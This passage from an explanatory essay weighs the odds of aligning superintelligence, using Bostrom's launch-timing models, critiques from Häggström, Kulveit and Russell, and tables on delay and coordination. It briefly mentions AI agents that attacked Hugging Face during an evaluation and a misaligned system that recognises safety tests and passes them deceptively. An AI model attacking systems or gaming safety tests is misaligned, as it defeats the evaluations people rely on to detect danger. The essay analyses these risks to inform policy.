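His evidence is mostly about how companies behave, and it can't show how hard alignment is. A careless company could still succeed if alignment is easy. But his evidence is a strong reason not to assume that developers will use every warning well. Stuart Russell also separates the two questions. According to Transformer, he thinks safe, aligned AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation.

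Karnofsky and Dickens disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Karnofsky puts the chance of success above 10% and Dickens puts the chance of extinction at 25% or more, so someone who puts the risk at 50% could agree with both. Both expect luck to matter a lot. Karnofsky stresses that small improvements can raise the chance that good luck will be enough, while Dickens stresses how many improvements companies are not making.

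### What a second chance is worth

A small invented example shows how much of the total can depend on second chances. Let a be the chance that an attempt to align an AI powerful enough to take over succeeds. Let s be the chance that, after a failure, people survive with control intact and use what they learned to try again. If a and s stay the same on every attempt, the chance G of eventually succeeding is

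G = a + (1 − a) × s × G, which gives G = a / (1 − (1 − a) × s).

| Chance of a usable second chance (s) | G if a is 10% | G if a is 30% | G if a is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 31% | 61% |
| 45% | 17% | 44% | 73% |
| 90% | 53% | 81% | 94% |

Two people who both give each attempt a 30% chance of success can therefore put the overall odds at 31% and 81%. The first agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that a failure is nearly always final, while the second agrees with Garriga-Alonso that people can fail many times and recover. Someone who expects nine in ten attempts to fail can still reach better than even odds if nearly all failures are survivable.

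The middle row shows why the technical odds aren't enough. Suppose that 90% of failures are survivable and easy to notice, but that companies and governments respond properly to only half of those. In the other half, they explain the failure away, or patch the symptom because a rival is close behind, and go on to a failure that nobody survives. The probability of a usable second chance is then 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, and the odds of success fall from 81% to 44%, even though the AI is no harder to align.

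Keeping a at 30% on every attempt ignores what a failure might change. People may learn from it and do better next time, which would raise the total. But a failure is also a sign that the problem is hard. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easier, with a 58% chance of success on each attempt, or harder, with a 2% chance. The first attempt still has a 30% chance on average. If each failure leaves a 90% chance of another usable attempt, the odds of eventual success are 93% for the easier problem and 17% for the harder one. The average is 55%, well below the 81% in the table.

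## What odds would justify going ahead

Suppose two people agree that a superintelligence launched tomorrow would have an 80% chance of turning out well. One has a fatal illness that it might cure, and she wants to go ahead. The other is healthy, has two small children, and thinks a one-in-five chance of losing them is unacceptable. They reach different conclusions from the same odds because they have different things to gain and lose, and because waiting would affect them differently.

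### Roulette and surgery

Stuart Russell thinks the companies building superintelligence are playing Russian roulette with everybody's lives. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) quotes him calling it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let them. With one bullet in six chambers, a player has a 17% chance of dying, which is close to many researchers' estimates of the risk from AI. Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and Yampolskiy expect worse odds. They wrote in 2023 that even a safer kind of AI would mean playing "with a live round in almost every chamber".

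In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) prefers to compare launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient. Someone with severe heart disease may reasonably accept a sizeable chance of dying in the operation if success would give her many more healthy years. Bostrom rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, which hardly any odds would make sensible to play, because a player who puts the gun down goes home unharmed, while people who don't build superintelligence still aren't safe, with about 170,000 people dying every day.

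### When a launch raises life expectancy

Bostrom starts by asking when an immediate launch would give people now alive more years, on average, than never launching. If a person's chance of dying is the same every year, and equal to m, she can expect to live another 1/m years. Let m<sub>0</sub> be yearly mortality today and m<sub>1</sub> yearly mortality after a successful launch. Let q<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>1</sub> be the quality of a year of life before and after. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, then

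value of never launching = q<sub>0</sub> / m<sub>0</sub>

value of launching now = (1 − x) × q<sub>1</sub> / m<sub>1</sub>

and launching has the higher value when

x < 1 − (q<sub>0</sub> × m<sub>1</sub>) / (q<sub>1</sub> × m<sub>0</sub>).

Bostrom assumes that the average person today has 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that superintelligence would find a way to stop ageing, giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People could then expect to live another 1,400 years. If those years are no better than today's, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, for a total of 60, the cut-off is 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

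| Life expectancy after success | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The cut-offs are high because the possible gain is so large compared with what people already have. A smaller gain lowers them quickly. If only one person in a hundred gets the treatments and the rest can still expect 40 years, average life expectancy after a success is 53.6 years, and the cut-off falls from 97% to 25%. Impatience also lowers the cut-off, to 44% if people value each year about 3% less than the year before, because most of the 1,400 years then count for almost nothing.

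An average also doesn't show how the years are spread. At a risk of 97%, launching gives people 42 years on average, but they would almost certainly die immediately, with a small chance of living for many centuries. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. His later models allow for this by giving each extra year less value the more years a person already has.

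One reader of the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* imagined killing 97% of people to give the other 3% 1,400 years each. In the simple model, this scores the same as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone, yet most people would find the killing appalling. Bostrom replied that he meant the model to show only that, if its assumptions hold, a launch would raise life expectancy at any risk up to that level, not that a 97% risk is "acceptable". He added that killing people may be worse than letting technology advance, even if the expected numbers match. This is a fair account of what such a calculation can establish, although his own tables list the cut-offs under the heading "Acceptable AI-risk".

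The cut-offs also cover only extinction. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher still, perhaps even 100%. But a permanent loss of control also counts as a catastrophe in this report, and his model leaves out that harm. Another LessWrong reader worries about an AI that faithfully serves a few powerful people and keeps everyone else in servitude, which could make a very long life worse than a short one.

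### How long to wait

If people wait, researchers may make the system safer, but other people will die in the meantime. Bostrom's second model looks for the best date to launch. The risk starts at p<sub>0</sub> and falls by the same proportion every year, so after t years it is p<sub>0</sub> × e<sup>−rt</sup>. (If it falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105.) Life expectancy, as seen from today, is

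E(t) = (1 − e<sup>−m<sub>0</sub>t</sup>) / m<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−m<sub>0</sub>t</sup> × (1 − p<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−rt</sup>) / m<sub>1</sub>.

The first part is the number of years a person can expect to live before the launch. The second part is her chance of living to see it, times the chance that it goes well, times the years she can then expect. E(t) is highest when the risk has fallen to

(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) / (m<sub>0</sub> + r).

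If the risk is already below that level, waiting lowers life expectancy. The table applies this formula to Bostrom's figures of 40 and 1,400 years.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93.4% | none | none | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69.3% | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
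| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's paper has 14.3 years in place of 31.4, a misprint that a reader found by rerunning the model.)

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch, so a long wait makes sense only at rates in between. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, waiting a year removes only half a percentage point of risk. About 2.5% of people die during that year, and an immediate launch would have had an even chance of saving them. If the risk instead falls by 90% a year, waiting is well worth it at first, but after two years there is hardly any risk left to remove.

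Launching early is much more dangerous when progress is slow than when it is fast. With fast progress, people launch at a risk of about 1%. With slow progress, they launch at 50%, because in the model they care only about their own remaining years and will die before the odds improve much. The slow case also depends most on how patient people are. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting the future by 3% a year raises the best wait from zero to 29 years.

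Bostrom expects safety progress to come in a burst once researchers have the finished system to study, followed by diminishing returns. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, then at 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which brings it down to about 10%. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and pause just before they release it.

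This advice depends on the system being safe to keep while researchers study it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so during an evaluation, and a superintelligence might act before its makers launch it. Bostrom also models safety tests, which let people launch sooner after passes and later after failures. He assumes that a system with a 30% risk of causing a catastrophe fails a test 30% of the time. A misaligned system that recognised the tests would fail less often, so a pass should probably reassure people less than the model implies.

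Several readers asked why superintelligence should be the only escape from ageing, when ordinary medical research or weaker AI might also extend lives. Bostrom agrees that such progress would be a reason to wait longer. In the scenario just described, with a starting risk of 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years, but it would be 18 years if mortality had already fallen to the level he expects after a successful launch. He doubts that such a fall will come quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people.

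### People who don't exist yet

Ageing doesn't kill humanity the way heart disease kills a patient, because children outlive their parents. A failed launch could kill everyone alive and leave no later generations. Bostrom's models count only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. One critic on LessWrong replied that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on very slim hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

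Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse this view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also argues that governments come closer to this view than to the opposite extreme, since they spend much more on amenities for today's citizens than on preventing climate change or managing nuclear waste. The critic accepted that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but replied that this is very different from not caring whether future generations exist. The critic seems right, and even a little concern for the future changes the results greatly.

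Another reader tested this by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. People would expect to live about 1,000 years instead of 1,120, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. The launch moved back by at least four years in every case in Bostrom's main table.

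The impersonal view counts possible future people as well as present ones. Bostrom explored its consequences in the 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, which he later summarized as showing that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quotes Bostrom's related claim from 2013 that cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives.

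That valuation implies a future containing at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives. About 62 million people now die each year, so a year's delay would lose at most about that many lives, even if superintelligence would have prevented every death. So on the impersonal view, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about six in a billion.

But even the impersonal view doesn't favour waiting forever, because something else could destroy humanity first. Let b be the yearly chance of extinction from all other causes, and suppose that a successful launch would remove it. Humanity then has the best chance of surviving if people launch when the risk from AI has fallen to

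b / (b + r).

If humanity's yearly chance of dying out from causes other than AI (b) is 0.1%, and AI risk falls by 10% a year, the launch should wait until AI risk is about 0.9%, compared with 18.6% in Bostrom's model. Starting from a risk of 20%, that means waiting 29 years instead of 8 months. The two formulas are nearly the same, but Bostrom's uses a person's yearly chance of dying, about 2.5%, in place of b.

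### Preferences and consent

People want other things besides a long life. In the LessWrong discussion, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit lists some that Bostrom's calculation omits, such as happy lives for one's children, the world not ending, and living in a world one can understand. Bostrom had already considered children. He expects concern for them, which favours waiting, and concern for ageing parents, which favours hurrying, to roughly cancel out. He also thinks AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better than anyone does now.

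Bostrom leaves the wish for the world not to end to a separate analysis of existential risk, which he hasn't written. This is a large omission, because people alive today have that wish, and a model that ignores it is incomplete even as an account of what they want. Häggström suspects that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. Neither he nor Bostrom has survey evidence on this.

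People who do want long lives would also disagree about the date. If success adds 20 years, someone who can expect to live another 5 years gains from a launch at any risk below 80%, while someone who can expect another 60 gains only if the risk is below 25%. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. He argues that a society that gives priority to its worst-off members should therefore hurry.

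A surgeon also needs the patient's consent, and Häggström's strongest complaint is that Bostrom says nothing about this. Häggström thinks that requiring consent from literally everyone would amount to a ban, which goes too far even for him, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Russell has a similar complaint about people who want to speed up. In an interview by Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, he asks what gives them the right to "make the human race go extinct without asking us".

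Bostrom touched on this when Kulveit accused him of letting a social planner overrule the patient. He said the figures could inform the choice whoever makes it, and that the processes that settle the matter probably won't be "morally optimal or maximally legitimate". He may well be right about that, but it doesn't answer Häggström, who asks whether a company may go ahead without permission.

A vote wouldn't remove the problem either. If 60% of the world agreed, 3.2 billion people would still face a risk they had not accepted. If the vote went the other way, a dying woman who would gladly take a 20% risk couldn't have the operation on her own. Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to leave a possible cure undeveloped, so the people put at risk without their agreement have the stronger complaint. But refusing also harms people, which the roulette comparison makes easy to forget.

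### The standard for reactors and asteroids

Russell would hold AI to the risk limits that people accept for other dangerous things. In Whitworth's interview, he accepts a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year. Because extinction is much worse, he sets its limit between one in 100 million and one in a billion, and concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Koch reports different limits in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, one in a million for a meltdown and one in 100 million for extinction, which is about the risk from an asteroid. Since some company heads admit to a risk near one in ten, Russell says there that AI exceeds the limit by a factor of ten million. In Transformer's account, companies must make their systems "millions of times safer".

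The multiples differ mainly because they start from different estimates of the risk. The first implies that AI now carries a risk of about 0.1% a year. The factor of ten million compares a yearly limit with a 10% risk with no stated period. Hubinger's 10% over a decade comes to about 1% a year, which is a million times the limit of one in 100 million. Even LeCun's figure of under 0.01% could exceed the limit. A risk just under 0.01%, spread over a century, would be nearly one in a million a year, or almost 100 times the limit.

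Bostrom's simplest cut-off and Russell's limit are so far apart that many disputes about the odds make no difference to the decision. In the forecasting study, the sceptics gave 0.12% and the worried group gave 20%. Both figures are well below Bostrom's 97% and well above anything Russell would allow, so the two groups would reach the same decision as each other whichever limit they used. Someone who has only a range, such as 5 to 30%, wouldn't need to narrow it to apply either limit.

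Russell's limit isn't especially strict given what is at stake. Extinction would kill about 800,000 times as many people as a meltdown that killed 10,000, yet his limit for extinction is only 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown. At a risk of one in 100 million a year, humanity would have a 99% chance of surviving that danger for a million years.

The argument against the limit is that it ignores what people give up by keeping to it. People tolerate very little risk from reactors partly because they can get electricity in other ways, and much more from heart surgery because the alternative is often death. Under the impersonal formula, the acceptable risk depends heavily on the alternative. Assume again that the risk from AI falls by 10% a year. If asteroids were the only other threat to humanity, at one in 100 million a year, people should wait until the risk from AI had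 fallen to about one in ten million. If nuclear war and engineered plagues bring the yearly threat to 0.1%, they should launch at 0.9%. So Russell's limit looks far more reasonable to someone who expects the world to be fairly safe without superintelligence.

Showing that a system met the limit would also be extremely hard, because even a small chance of a flaw in the safety argument would keep the total risk well above that limit. The standard would amount to a ban for the foreseeable future. Russell seems willing to accept that. He compares superintelligence to a plane that the whole world boards and that never lands, and says people can't get on unless they are "absolutely sure that everyone has done their job".

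Unlike Russell, Yampolskiy thinks nobody can ever make superintelligence safe. He and Hunt argued that the stakes are too high to accept merely probabilistic confidence that people can control an AI. In September 2026 he told the podcast The Great Simplification that "a pause is not enough" and the ban must be permanent, because control would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake. Since nobody can offer certainty, this standard rules out building superintelligence whatever the odds. But nobody can be certain that humanity will survive without superintelligence either, so the same standard, applied evenly, would also rule out going without it.

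### How much effort and delay

The risk depends on what people do. Greenblatt, who helped investigate the July attack, has written that people could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7% if there were political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. Transformer quotes his view that "risk is very elastic to how much people try". Someone deciding whether to go ahead therefore needs an estimate of the risk at each level of effort.

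The table shows how this changes the choice. The 7% risk comes from Greenblatt, and the other risks and all the delays are invented. The middle columns use Bostrom's model, with a life expectancy of either 1,400 or 60 years after a success. The last column gives the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch if other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction.

| Effort | Delay | Risk at launch | Life expectancy (1,400 if it works) | Life expectancy (60 if it works) | Humanity survives |
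|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 years | 50% | 700 years | 30 years | 50% |
| Companies act alone | 2 years | 25% | 1,001 years | 45 years | 75% |
| Strong coordination | 10 years | 7% | 1,023 years | 52 years | 92% |
| Coordination and a much longer wait | 30 years | 1% | 676 years | 49 years | 96% |

If the only options are to launch superintelligence at once or never, people with different hopes for it reach opposite conclusions. Suppose the odds of success are even. Someone who expects 1,400 years of life from a success wants to launch, because half of that is 700 years, far more than the 40 she has now. Someone who expects 60 years wants to refuse, because 30 is less than 40. If strong coordination is also an option, both prefer it to either extreme, and so does someone who cares only about humanity's survival. They still disagree about how long to wait, and the third person would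 rather wait the full 30 years.

The table also shows why someone who cares mainly about her own lifespan might not push very hard for coordination. For her, most of the gain comes from the companies' first two years of work. Coordination cuts the risk by another 18 percentage points, but she may die during the extra eight years, so her life expectancy rises only from 1,001 to 1,023 years.

Attempts to coordinate can also backfire. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do so, such as work moving into secret or military projects, countries cheating, a temporary halt becoming a permanent ban, or computing power accumulating and causing a sudden leap when the pause ends. Suppose a failed attempt leaves a 50% risk after two years, instead of the 25% the companies would have achieved alone. A person who expects 1,400 years from a success should then support the attempt only if it has at least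 a 94% chance of working. For someone who cares about humanity's survival, the threshold is 59%. If a failed attempt would leave the companies' own efforts in place, both should support it whatever its chances.

In practice, nobody can choose a row from the table. Russell says the heads of the leading companies would each like to disarm but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. One of them told him that only governments could stop the race, and that they probably wouldn't until after a Chernobyl-scale disaster. A company that puts the risk from its own system at 20% and from its rival's at 30% may conclude that launching first makes the world safer. Its rival may think its own system is the safer one, and both may still prefer a coordinated launch with a 7% risk.

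Governments could also accept more risk than would be best for humanity. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its country's destruction in a war might use that figure in the formula instead of humanity's 0.1%. It would then launch once the risk fell to 8.7%, rather than waiting for 0.9%. Better safety research could therefore bring its launch forward. If a new technique cut the risk from 20% to 5%, the government would have reason to launch at once, before anyone could negotiate the longer wait that would be better for everyone else.
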